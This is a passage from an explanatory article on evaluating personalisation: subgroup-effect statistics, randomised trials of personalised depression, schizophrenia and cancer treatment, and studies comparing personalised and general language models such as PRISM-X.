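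Correcting the threshold doesn't correct the estimates. In the earlier experiment with 20 types of 100 users, each type's gap had a standard error of 10 points. If every type prefers terse answers by 5 points, the type with the highest estimate will appear to prefer them by 24 points on average. The type with the lowest estimate will appear to prefer detailed answers by 14 points on average, and a developer might well mistake this for a crossover.

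Peto recommends giving little weight to each subgroup's results and assuming that the treatment's proportional benefit is about the same for everyone. This is close to partial pooling with a very small weight on each group's own data.

### Honest splitting

*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) proposes a way to search for groups without exaggerating the differences between them. It calls a method *honest* if it uses different information to choose the groups and to estimate the effects within them. The researcher randomly divides the data in two, and an algorithm searches the first part for characteristics that separate people with large effects from people with small ones. The researcher then uses the second part to estimate the effect in each group, with an ordinary confidence interval. Because the search didn't use the second part, it doesn't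 bias these estimates.

Honest splitting makes each estimate less precise. If the developer uses 1,000 users to pick the one of the 20 types that seems to prefer terse answers most, and measures its gap on the other 1,000, the estimate will average the correct 5 points instead of 24. But its standard error will be 14 points, so the developer still won't know whether this type prefers terse answers. Athey and Imbens partly account for this by making the algorithm avoid groups too small to measure well.

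*Honesty in Causal Forests* (Hou and Fernández-Loría, 2025) argues that causal forests, which average many subgroup searches to predict the effect on each individual, shouldn't by default use separate data to find subgroups and estimate effects. Searching with less data makes the algorithm more likely to miss characteristics that matter. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, "honest" forests, which split the data this way, needed up to 27% more data to be as accurate as forests that used all the data for both steps. The disadvantage was greatest when effects differed a lot between people, and splitting worked reasonably well when differences were small or hard to detect.

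Their criterion is the accuracy of individual predictions, but reporting that a particular group differs requires an unbiased estimate with a valid confidence interval. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) presents a much more elaborate search method for clinical trials and still keeps separate data for the final estimates.

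### Judging a claim about one type

Statistical tests ignore whether a difference was plausible to begin with. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, offer a checklist known as ICEMAN that takes this into account. For a single randomised trial, it has five main questions:

1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
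2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

Each question has four possible answers. For the interaction test, these are divided at p-values of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The assessor then rates the claim's overall credibility as very low (under 25% probability that the difference exists), low (25–50%), moderate (51–75%) or high (over 75%).

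If a developer claimed that novices want more explanation than experts, the claim would do well on the first two questions, given the research on expertise reversal. If the developer searched through a hundred characteristics and found that people who write after midnight want longer answers, that claim would do badly on both questions, and a very low p-value wouldn't make up for it.

Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist's thresholds are arbitrary. They also don't know how well the ratings predict which findings will hold up, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup results.

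### Testing a ranking of users

Some systems don't sort users into types but score each one by how much they should benefit from a response. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) describes a test of whether such scores carry any information. For each fraction $u$ of users, it takes the average benefit among the users with the highest scores and subtracts the average benefit among everyone:

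$$\text{TOC}(u)=\text{average benefit in the top }u-\text{average benefit overall}.$$

In the original expert-and-novice example, detailed answers add 0.4 for novices and subtract 0.2 for experts, an average of −0.02. A perfect ranking puts all the novices first, so the curve is 0.42 for the top 30% of users, 0.18 for the top half and zero for everyone. For a useless ranking, the curve is zero throughout, apart from noise. A weighted average summarises the curve in one number. With equal weights, this number is about 0.22 for the perfect ranking. If it is clearly above zero among users whose data wasn't used to learn the scores, the ranking is informative, but this alone doesn't establish a crossover.

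Like learned rules, rankings can look excellent on the data that produced them. *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2026) assessed predictions of who would benefit from aspirin after a stroke. On a related measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, one method scored 0.972 on the patients used to train it and 0.491 on other patients from the same trial.

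### Learning styles

Many teachers believe that "visual learners" should get pictures and "verbal learners" text. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) sets out the evidence needed to support such claims. Researchers must classify students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The results must then show a crossover, meaning that the method that works best for one style is different from the method that works best for another.

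Pashler and colleagues found plenty of evidence that students have preferences, but only one study that arguably met these conditions. Its result depended on about a third of the 324 students tested, and outliers had been removed without explanation. Several well-designed studies found no benefit from matching. In one, researchers tried nearly 20 ways of separating visual from verbal learners, and none showed that students did better with help screens suited to their style. Pashler and colleagues concluded that the evidence didn't justify using learning styles in teaching, but noted that many versions of the idea had never been properly tested.

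Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, later pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that students did better by about 0.3 standard deviations when the teaching matched their style. But this average benefit can be positive without a crossover. Suppose visual learners score 80 with pictures and 60 with text, while verbal learners score 72 with pictures and 70 with text. If the groups are equally large, matching gives an average of 75 and mismatching gives 66, but giving everyone pictures gives 76.

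Only 11 of the 42 learning measures, or 26%, showed a benefit from matching for at least two styles. This test was easy to pass because the estimates only had to be positive, not significant. With two styles and effects equally likely to be positive or negative, a quarter of measures would pass by chance. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also found that most of the studies that passed fell short of the quality standards they applied, and they advise against widespread use of matching.

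In one reported experiment, students did better with materials that matched a learning style the researchers had falsely told them they had. Matching their actual style made no difference. Chatbot users might similarly rate an answer more highly just because they know it has been adapted for them.

### Could a health app's tailoring be chance?

Systems that learn as they go can also produce false patterns because their own random choices affect the data they learn from. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns in HeartSteps, an app that encouraged 91 people with high blood pressure to be more active. Five times a day, an algorithm decided whether to send each user a suggestion, such as going for a walk. It was more likely to send one when it estimated a higher chance that the suggestion would increase the user's steps over the next half hour.

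For some users, the algorithm nearly always predicted that sending a suggestion would be better than not sending one, so it appeared to have learned what worked for them. To test whether this could be chance, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model of each user's step counts, removed the effect of suggestions from it, and reran the algorithm on the simulated data. They repeated the whole trial 500 times, and any tailoring that appeared was spurious because suggestions had no effect in the simulations.

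| Apparent pattern | Users in the real trial | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts nearly always favour one choice | 18 of 63 | Yes: about 20% of simulated trials had more |
| Forecasts nearly always favour sending | 17 of 63 | No: no simulated trial had as many |
| Forecasts depend on how variable recent activity was | 39 of 60 | No: no simulated trial had as many |
| Forecasts depend on location | 7 of 12 | No: no simulated trial had as many |
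| Forecasts depend on use of the app | 4 of 43 | Yes: simulated trials had more |

The app's designers expected its usefulness to depend on how much people used it, but the apparent effect was no more than noise. For 17 users, sending nearly always looked better, which is probably not a fluke. But because the same choice looked better for all of them, this is stronger evidence for a common response than for treating users differently. The findings for activity and location are more relevant to tailoring, although they depend on the model of step counts being right.

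The simulations also kept the same users each time, so they tested whether the algorithm's random choices could have produced the patterns, but not whether a different group of users would show them. Ghosh and colleagues suggest resampling the users as well to test that.

### Why held-out users are needed

The same problem arises when a chatbot developer collects many comparisons from each person. Suppose 20 experts and 20 novices each make 50 comparisons between terse and detailed answers. As in the partial pooling example, people choose the terse answer 60% of the time on average, and individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Experts and novices don't differ on average.

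If the developer treats the 2,000 comparisons as independent, the standard error of the difference between the groups seems to be 2.2 points. It is actually 6.6, because the 20 experts may happen to include several people who love terse answers. An interaction test at the 5% level that assumes independence will therefore find a difference 52% of the time when none exists. More comparisons from the same 40 people would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 6.3 points. Recruiting another 40 people would reduce it to 4.7.

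Checking the difference on a held-out half of each person's comparisons doesn't reveal the error, because both halves come from the same experts who prefer terse responses. The estimates from the two halves will have a correlation of 0.83, so the check will usually seem to confirm a chance difference. Estimates from two separate sets of people would be uncorrelated.

Held-out comparisons are enough to test how well a system has learned its existing users' preferences. But a rule for user types has to work for new experts and novices, so the developer should set aside some people, along with all their comparisons, before looking for types.

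## What happened when medicine tested personalised treatment in randomised trials?

A treatment rule that does well on held-out patients can still fail in a clinic. Doctors may ignore its advice, or the advice may come too late to make a difference. Medical researchers therefore sometimes test a rule by using it to guide treatment for a randomly chosen half of the patients, giving the other half usual care, and comparing the two groups' outcomes.

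### What such a trial measures

The difference between the groups estimates how much better the rule is than usual care. If $a^*$ is the single treatment that would do best if everyone got it, this difference has two parts:

$$V(\pi)-V(\text{usual})=\underbrace{V(\pi)-V(a^*)}_{\text{tailoring}}+\underbrace{V(a^*)-V(\text{usual})}_{\text{better default}}.$$

Say 50% of patients recover under usual care, 58% would recover if they all took the best single drug, and 60% recover under the personalised rule. A trial comparing the rule with usual care will show a gain of 10 percentage points, but only 2 of them come from treating patients differently from one another. The other 8 come from changing doctors' habits, which a simple guideline might also do. A trial with only these two groups can't separate the two effects.

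A gain is also harder to detect if the rule and the doctors often agree. If they would choose the same treatment for 60% of patients, a 10-point gain among the other 40% is a 4-point gain overall. The sample needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if 776 patients are enough to detect a 10-point gain, detecting a 4-point gain takes about 4,850.

### PReDicT: spotting early who isn't responding

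Up to half of people with depression don't respond to the first drug they try, and finding out often takes four to six weeks. Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues (2021), in *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*, tested an algorithm meant to shorten the wait.

Depressed people tend to see ambiguous faces as less happy than other people do, and antidepressants start to shift this bias before patients feel much better. In the PReDicT trial, patients about to start a common type of antidepressant filled in a symptom questionnaire and named the emotions on faces shown for half a second. They repeated both a week later, and the algorithm used the changes to predict whether the drug was working. If it predicted failure, the patient's doctor received advice to raise the dose, switch drugs or add another one. These patients took the test again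 after the second week.

The trial randomised 913 patients in five European countries. After eight weeks, depression scores had at least halved for 55.9% of patients in the algorithm group and 51.8% in the usual-care group. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.89 to 1.56, corresponds to a response rate between about 3 percentage points lower than usual care and 11 points higher. That range includes both no effect and the 10-point gain the researchers had designed the trial to detect.

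Two of the thirteen secondary comparisons favoured the algorithm. Anxiety fell by an extra 0.68 points on a 21-point scale by week 8 (p = 0.04), but this would not be significant after correcting for thirteen tests. The evidence for better daily functioning at 24 weeks was stronger (p = 0.004), although only 58% of patients supplied data on it, and the difference was no longer significant at 48 weeks. Browning and colleagues argue that the benefit should be expected to fade, because the test is supposed to help patients find an effective drug sooner, not to make the drugs work better. When clinicians rated the patients' depression, response rates were almost identical, at 57.6% and 58.4%.

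By a rough calculation, the algorithm could have helped only a small share of patients. It was 57.5% accurate. Suppose that half of patients wouldn't respond to their first drug, and that the algorithm was equally accurate for responders and non-responders. Out of 100 patients, it would correctly flag about 29 of the 50 non-responders. Doctors changed the treatment of 65% of flagged patients within two weeks, compared with 20% of similar patients under usual care, so the algorithm would have led to an early change for only about 13 non-responders. More than three quarters of those changes would have had to succeed to raise the overall response rate by 10 points. Most changes were to the dose, and Browning and colleagues note doubt about whether higher doses of common antidepressants work better.

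The trial had other weaknesses. Patients could work out which group they were in. The same doctors treated both groups, so the doctors may have become used to changing treatment early. Several authors owned shares in the company that owns the test, although this would matter more if the main result had been positive.

### Stratified care: who should get intensive therapy

England's public talking-therapy services normally use *stepped care*. Most patients start with a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help in up to eight half-hour sessions, and move on to longer psychotherapy if they don't improve. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) compared this with using an algorithm to choose each patient's first treatment. The algorithm predicts a patient's chance of recovery from symptoms, personality traits, difficulties in daily life,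 employment, and race and ethnicity. It recommends that "complex" cases, meaning patients with a poor outlook, start straight away with the longer psychotherapy, which lasts up to 20 one-hour sessions.

The researchers randomised 30 clinicians who carried out initial assessments, 15 to each approach. They analysed depression outcomes for the 802 of 951 patients whose depression was serious enough at the start to be included. With the algorithm, 52.3% improved substantially and ended below the threshold for clinical depression, compared with 45.1% under stepped care (p = 0.03 after adjusting for initial severity). Treatment with the algorithm cost £104.50 more per patient. The algorithm has about a 50% chance of being worth its cost if a health service would pay £1,320 for each additional patient who improves, and a 90% chance if it would pay £3,050.

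However, 56.9% of patients in the algorithm group received intensive treatment at some point, compared with 29.1% in the other group. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this increase alone might explain the result, without better matching. If intensive treatment raises a typical patient's chance of improving by 26 percentage points, giving it to an extra 28% of patients would produce the whole 7-point gain even if the service chose them at random. If it raises the chance by only 10 points, the extra treatment would account for about 3 of the 7 points. We can't tell from this trial which case is closer to the truth. A trial could distinguish them by adding a third group that receives the same amount of intensive therapy but whose clinicians don't see the algorithm's predictions.

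The results give some reason to doubt the matching explanation. The researchers expected the gain to come from complex cases, but the improvement there was small and uncertain (39.4% against 33.8%). The gain among the other patients was larger (58.3% against 48.3%), but not significantly larger, so the trial doesn't show that the algorithm works better for easier cases. Still, the algorithm was mainly meant to identify complex cases, and there is no clear evidence that it helped those patients.

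Clinicians using the algorithm sent 286 patients directly to intensive treatment, but only 160 of all the patients in their group were complex cases, so at least 126 were sent for some other reason. The software also applied national guidelines that reserve intensive therapy for certain conditions, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, so it may have improved care partly by making clinicians follow existing rules more consistently.

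The timing of measurement may also have made the algorithm look more effective than it was. Delgadillo and colleagues measured outcomes at each patient's last session, which tended to come later for patients in longer therapy, and some people recover with time anyway.

The statistical evidence is also fragile. The main analysis treats patients as independent, although each clinician assessed about 27 of them. The researchers had tested for differences between clinicians and found no significant ones (p = 0.11). But a correlation of only 0.02 between the outcomes of patients with the same assessor would raise the main result's p-value above 0.05. The correlation may well be smaller than that, because the assessors didn't deliver the treatment.

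### PETRUSHKA: asking patients which side effects they want to avoid

The most encouraging of the depression trials tested PETRUSHKA, a tool that helps patients and doctors choose an antidepressant. Andrea Cipriani, a psychiatrist at Oxford, and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in March 2026.

*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool scores each drug. The expected reduction in symptoms, the patient's likelihood of stopping the drug, and its side effects each count for a third of the score. Patients say which side effects they most want to avoid, and the tool divides the side-effect third accordingly. It then shows the patient three drugs, with the predicted chance of each chosen side effect, and reveals a drug's name only after the patient and doctor have selected it.

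The predictions combine two kinds of data. Records of 187,757 English patients taking fluoxetine (Prozac) show how someone with given characteristics tends to do on that drug. Data from 130 randomised trials, with about 40,000 participants, show how 15 other drugs compare with it. For symptoms, the calculation is

$$\text{outcome on drug }X=\text{outcome on fluoxetine}+\text{effect of }X\text{ relative to fluoxetine}.$$

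The tool uses the same fluoxetine prediction for every drug it scores, so which drug has the largest expected reduction in symptoms depends only on the relative effects. The trials allowed these effects to vary with characteristics such as age and severity.

For side effects and for stopping treatment, the tool uses a single odds ratio per drug for all patients. If a drug multiplies the odds of nausea by 1.5, a patient with a 10% risk on the reference drug has a 14% risk on this one, and a patient with a 30% risk has a 39% risk. The drug is worse for nausea in both patients. Individual risks can still affect how much nausea matters compared with other outcomes, but much of the scope for tailoring comes from patients' preferences.

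This makes the statistical problem much easier. Mirtazapine often causes weight gain but relatively few sexual problems, while escitalopram tends to do the reverse. Two patients with the same biology can therefore have different best drugs if they dislike different side effects, so the tool can personalise treatment without detecting a crossover interaction in how the drugs work. Its scores resemble the low-rank reward models described earlier, which combine shared measurements of each option with personal weights. Trials had already measured most of the shared part, and patients could state their own weights for side effects. The process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

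The trial randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK, and 493 entered the main analysis. Within eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their first drug, compared with 27% under usual care (95% confidence interval for the relative risk, 0.44 to 0.88). Fewer PETRUSHKA patients stopped because of side effects (9% against 16%), which fits the tool's emphasis.

Patients can stay on a drug without getting better, and depression scores didn't differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients in the PETRUSHKA group rated their depression 1.9 points lower on a 27-point scale, after adjustment. But these ratings came from 258 people, about half of the eligible participants. If the tool made no difference to the other half, its average effect would be about 1 point. Patients also knew whether the tool had helped choose their drug, which may have influenced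 their ratings. Assessors who didn't know whether the tool had been used found no significant difference in symptoms at 8 or 24 weeks, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026).

The same report shows that the two groups took very different drugs:

| PETRUSHKA group | Share | Usual care | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
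| Mirtazapine | 29% | Sertraline | 52% |
| Escitalopram | 28% | Citalopram | 15% |
| Vortioxetine | 24% | Fluoxetine | 9% |

Doctors providing usual care gave half of their patients sertraline, while the tool steered about four fifths of its patients towards three other drugs. Giving everyone the same one of those three might have worked nearly as well. The fairly even split among the three suggests that patients did receive different drugs for different reasons, but the trial had no group in which everyone started on a single drug such as escitalopram, so it can't show how much of the 10-point gain came from tailoring.

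Another possibility is that the conversation helped. Someone who has just spent time choosing a drug may be more willing to put up with its side effects. Cipriani acknowledges in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that the design can't separate the effect of better matching from that of greater involvement in the decision. The next trial will be double-blind, partly to separate the two.

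The tool seemed less useful to psychiatrists than to family doctors. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that in primary care, 36 of 226 patients stopped their drug with the tool and 66 of 234 without it. The difference wasn't significant among psychiatrists' patients. Gregory Simon, who wrote an editorial accompanying the trial, suggests this is because psychiatrists already know more about the newer drugs, or because their patients are more motivated to continue.

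These explanations may be premature. Subtracting the primary-care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people. Of these, 5 of the 15 with the tool stopped their drugs, as did 3 of the 18 without it, which is too few to establish much about psychiatrists. The effects in the two settings differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of statistical significance.

### Schizophrenia: predictions that don't travel

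The trials above tested whether using a prediction improves care. The prediction must first work on new patients. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examined this requirement using data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The 1,513 patients had taken either a drug or a placebo. The models used up to 217 variables, including symptoms, medical history and blood tests, to predict who would be in remission after four weeks.

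Chekroud and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy for patients who went into remission and its accuracy for those who didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Patients used to test the model | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build it | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
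| Patients from a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| A fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The fall from 0.72 to 0.60 is ordinary overfitting, which testing on held-out patients reveals. Those patients couldn't reveal the further fall to 0.54, because they came from the same trial and shared its recruitment methods and treatment protocol. A model can't learn the effect of a characteristic that doesn't vary within its trial, however much that characteristic matters elsewhere. It can also learn patterns that hold only in that trial, and testing on held-out patients from the same trial won't detect this.

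Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the trials' patients may have differed too much, that the trials may have collected the wrong information, or that outcomes may depend too heavily on context. The patients certainly differed, with remission rates ranging from 24% in the trial of older adults to 47% among people having their first episode. But models transferred poorly even between the two most similar trials, and a different machine learning method gave similar results.

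Two of Chekroud's co-authors later contributed to a study with more encouraging results, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025). It built models from one trial of 594 people with established schizophrenia and another of 323 people having their first episode, then tested each model on the other trial's patients. Balanced accuracy for predicting remission after three months was 63.5% in one direction and 65.7% in the other. This suggests that such predictions can sometimes carry over between quite different groups of patients, although accuracy varied with sex, ethnicity and medication.

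Predictions of how severe symptoms would be after three months carried over best, with correlations of 0.4 and 0.58 between predicted and actual scores. This is partly because people who start with severe symptoms often still have them later. For the percentage change in symptoms, the correlations were only 0.2 and 0.14, so the models explained no more than about 4% of the variation in how much patients improved.

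An accurate forecast of improvement isn't enough to choose a treatment. If one patient has a 70% chance of remission on either of two drugs and another has a 20% chance on either, a perfect model would distinguish the patients, but its predictions would give no reason to prefer one drug over the other. PReDicT's algorithm had a similar limitation, since it predicted that a drug would fail but not what would work instead.

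### Two cancer trials

The French SHIVA trial, which Le Tourneau and colleagues published in 2015, found no clear benefit from matching cancer drugs to the genes and proteins of patients' tumours, although these seem a firmer basis for tailoring than a questionnaire about mood. The 195 patients had various advanced cancers that standard treatments had failed to control, and a molecular abnormality that an existing drug could target. The researchers randomly assigned them to the matching drug or to a treatment of their physician's choice. Patients went a median of 2.3 months without their disease getting worse on the matched drugs, and 2.0 months on the physicians' choices (hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.19).

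The matching rule was based on the assumption that a drug aimed at an abnormality would work wherever in the body that abnormality occurred. This assumption is often wrong. For example, drugs that block a mutated protein called BRAF shrink many melanomas but do little on their own for bowel cancers with the same mutation. SHIVA is therefore evidence against that matching rule as applied with the drugs available at the time, but it doesn't show that all molecular matching fails.

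In 2018, Sparano and colleagues reported TAILORx, a trial of a narrower question. Many women with early breast cancer had chemotherapy as well as hormone treatment after surgery, although most would not have relapsed without the chemotherapy. A test of 21 genes in the tumour gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of recurrence. In the trial, women scoring 10 or less had hormone treatment alone, and those scoring 26 or more also had chemotherapy. The researchers randomised the 6,711 women scoring 11 to 25 to hormone treatment with or without chemotherapy.

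After nine years, 83.3% of the women assigned to hormone treatment alone were alive without a recurrence or a new cancer, compared with 84.3% of those also assigned to chemotherapy. By the researchers' standard, this showed that leaving out chemotherapy was not meaningfully worse. There were signs that chemotherapy still helped some women aged 50 or under with gene scores from 16 to 25, so age may matter as well as the score.

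TAILORx randomised the treatment itself among patients for whom the right choice was uncertain, rather than comparing a rule with usual care. The two groups' assigned treatments therefore always differed, so agreement between rule and doctor couldn't dilute the result. TAILORx also found that most women with middling scores should get the same treatment. The evidence that high scorers benefit from chemotherapy came from other work, mainly a reanalysis of an older randomised trial using stored tumour samples. Together, the two results justify treating women differently according to their scores.

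### What the successful trials have in common

| Trial | Choice the rule had to make | Did it ask for preferences? | Earlier randomised evidence for the rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReDicT | Keep or change the drug | Only through the doctor | No | No significant gain |
| Stratified care | Low or high intensity | Only through the clinician | No | More patients improved |
| PETRUSHKA | Up to 16 drugs, narrowed to three | Yes | Yes, on how the drugs compare | Fewer patients stopped |
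| SHIVA | Several targeted drugs | No | Mostly from other cancers | No significant gain |
| TAILORx | Chemotherapy or none | No | Yes | Most could forgo chemotherapy |

Prior randomised evidence is the feature that best matches which trials succeeded. PETRUSHKA and TAILORx started from trials that had compared the available treatments, while PReDicT and SHIVA relied on a plausible mechanism without earlier tests of whether acting on it helped. Stratified care is the exception, but its gain may have come from giving more treatment.

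The regret bounds explain why having few options should help, but it isn't enough. PReDicT involved only a choice between keeping and changing a drug, and its prediction was too weak to improve that choice much. PETRUSHKA started with 16 drugs but could use data from many trials of them.

Asking patients what they want looks promising because it replaces an uncertain inference with a direct answer, but PETRUSHKA is the only one of these trials that formally built patients' answers into its recommendations. In a *JAMA* editorial contrasting preferences with biomarkers, Simon describes early research on personalising depression treatment as "decades of disappointment", because neither the type of depression nor genetic tests or brain scans reliably predicted who would respond to which drug.

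Five trials are too few to establish which features matter, especially if we look for those features after seeing the results. Doing so is the same mistake as searching for subgroups after a trial has ended.

Better experiments could test the competing explanations. A *factorial trial* of PETRUSHKA, which Cipriani mentions as one option, could have four groups:

| | Standard choice of drug | Tool's choice of drug |
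|---|---|---|
| Doctor doesn't discuss preferences | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Doctor discusses preferences | Group 3 | Group 4 |

In groups 2 and 4, the tool would use answers from a questionnaire that every patient filled in beforehand. Comparing the columns would show the effect of the drugs, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the conversation. A fifth group, in which everyone started on the same well-tolerated drug, would separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of a better default drug. Such a trial would have to be much larger, because if each explanation accounts for half of the 10-point gain, detecting either one takes about four times as many patients as detecting the total.

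An average result can also hide worse outcomes for one group. A trial of gene-guided warfarin dosing found no overall difference, but Black patients did worse with gene-guided dosing. None of the three depression trials was large enough to rule out a similar pattern.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

An adaptive chatbot can raise satisfaction by tailoring its responses or by having a better default. As with the *ExPerT* experiment, the rise counts as a gain from tailoring only if the chatbot also beats the best single style used for everyone. It is also useful to compare it with a chatbot that uses the same mix of styles but assigns them to users at random, which is like giving more people intensive therapy without choosing who gets it.

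The warning from the schizophrenia trials also applies to response policies. A rule learned from one company's customers or from paid raters may fail with another group of users, even if it passes every test on held-out people from the first group. Cipriani gives doctors similar advice in an interview with HCPLive (2026), calling predicting outcomes for people outside the original data "the big challenge".

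But response policies are easier to test than treatment rules in several ways. A chatbot carries out its policy every time, whereas doctors in PReDicT acted on only 65% of the algorithm's warnings. Blinding is simple because users needn't know that an answer has been adapted to them. A developer can also work out what both policies would do for each user, then compare satisfaction only among users they would treat differently. In the earlier example, where the rule and usual care disagree about 40% of cases, this reduces the sample needed from about 4,850 people to 1,940. A medical trial usually can't do this, because nobody records what the doctor would have prescribed without the rule.

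Mistakes may also be quicker to correct. Someone who gets an answer that is too brief can ask for an explanation immediately, while a patient on the wrong antidepressant may lose weeks.

The comparison between PETRUSHKA and a chatbot is weakest on prior evidence. Escitalopram is the same substance in every trial, so PETRUSHKA could reuse decades of measurements. "A detailed answer" can mean many different texts, and its quality changes whenever the developer updates the model. There is no equivalent of 130 randomised trials showing how often a given style of answer confuses people, bores them or leaves out something they needed. A chatbot can easily ask users what they most want to avoid, as PETRUSHKA did, but there is much less evidence about which response will avoid it.

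## Do personalised language models do better than one good general model?

A general language model doesn't give everybody the same answer. It reads the request, and requests reveal a lot about the people who write them. Someone who asks what an atom is probably wants a simpler explanation than someone who asks about orbital hybridisation, and if a user writes "keep it short", any good model will comply. Knowing more about the user helps only if it improves on what the request already shows. With $x$ for the request and $u$ for everything else the system knows about the user, the benefit of personalisation is

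$$\max_{\pi(x,u)}V(\pi)\;-\;\max_{\pi(x)}V(\pi).$$

To measure this, researchers have to compare a personalised model with the best general one they can build, preferably from the same data. Users should judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Such tests are rare. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a 2025 conference on language technology and found that only two had run studies with real end users.

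### A blind test with 530 users

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the fairest test in *PRISM-X*. They went back to 530 of the people whose ratings make up the PRISM dataset, two years after collecting them, and had each person talk to four models side by side. The first was a generic model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The second was the same model trained further on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had the same training plus a personal component, which gives each user their own weights on a set of shared vectors, much like the low-rank designs described earlier. The fourth had no extra training, but its instructions included a description of the user.

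| Model | Share of first answers chosen | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The model in the third row scored almost 6 points higher than the one in the first, but the pooled model achieved about three quarters of that gain without information about the individual user. Tailoring to the individual added 1.46 points, so comparing only the first and third rows would have overstated the effect of personalisation. The 1.46-point gain was statistically significant for ratings, but not when participants ranked the models after their conversations.

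Part of the advantage of both trained models may come from length. Their first answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the one given a description of the user, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage and most of the disadvantage of the model given a user description. It's hard to know how far to trust this adjustment, because longer answers may be better. Length probably doesn't explain the gap between personal and pooled training, since those models' first answers were about equally long.

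The gap between the personalised and pooled models may not be as small in other settings. Each participant had rated responses in only a few conversations, and a system with years of someone's feedback might do better. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that if people kept asking about the same topics in the same style, the pooled model could have inferred their preferences from the requests alone. The models were also small, and the researchers expect larger ones to make better use of a description of the user.

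### When users disagree enough for tailoring to help

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three sets of preferences. It measured how often reward models predicted which of two existing responses a user preferred.

Two things limit how much personalisation can help: how well a single shared model already predicts each user's choices, and how consistent those choices are. In a set of Reddit summaries judged by five real annotators, the majority's choice matched each annotator's own choice 81% to 87% of the time. If people would repeat their own choices about 90% of the time, even perfect personalisation could add only 3 to 9 percentage points over predicting the majority's choice.

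| Whose preferences | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Each user's agreement with the majority | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five human annotators | 49% | 81–87% | Little |
| Eight reward models | 87% | 33–93% | Clear |
| Six simulated users with opposing tastes | 100% | 51–59% | Largest |

The methods' accuracy differed by as much as 36% on artificial users designed to disagree strongly, but nearly all of them did about equally well on the human annotators' choices. The best method on all three sets belongs to the same framework as Kirk and colleagues' personal training. It beat separate reward models for each user by up to 6%, because it could also learn from other users.

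Personalisation also made a reward model worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned responses, an effect Dong and colleagues call a "personalization tax". They took a model that was already good at this, retrained it on one user's preferences at a time, and tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, but barely changed after training on the human annotators' preferences, which left little to personalise.

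The test measured how reward models rank responses, so it doesn't show that a personalised chatbot would be 20% more likely to give dangerous advice. Retraining on anyone's preferences can also damage a model's other abilities, so the right comparison is a model retrained on pooled preferences. Still, the result is a good reason to check safety separately. A user's choices between two writing styles contain no information about how to handle a request for help with a crime, and a reward model that learns only from those choices may lose what it had learned about such requests.

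### Ranking responses and writing them

Most methods for personalisation produce a reward model, but users need a model that writes. Training a separate chatbot for every user would be very expensive. A cheaper option is *reward-guided decoding*, which keeps one language model and uses the personal reward model to influence each token. If $P(v)$ is the probability the language model gives to a candidate token $v$, and $r_u(v)$ is the reward model's score for adding it, the system picks the likely candidate with the highest

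$$\log P(v)+\lambda\,r_u(v),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the personal influence. A reward model that is good at comparing finished responses may be poor at this, because it has to score half-written sentences.

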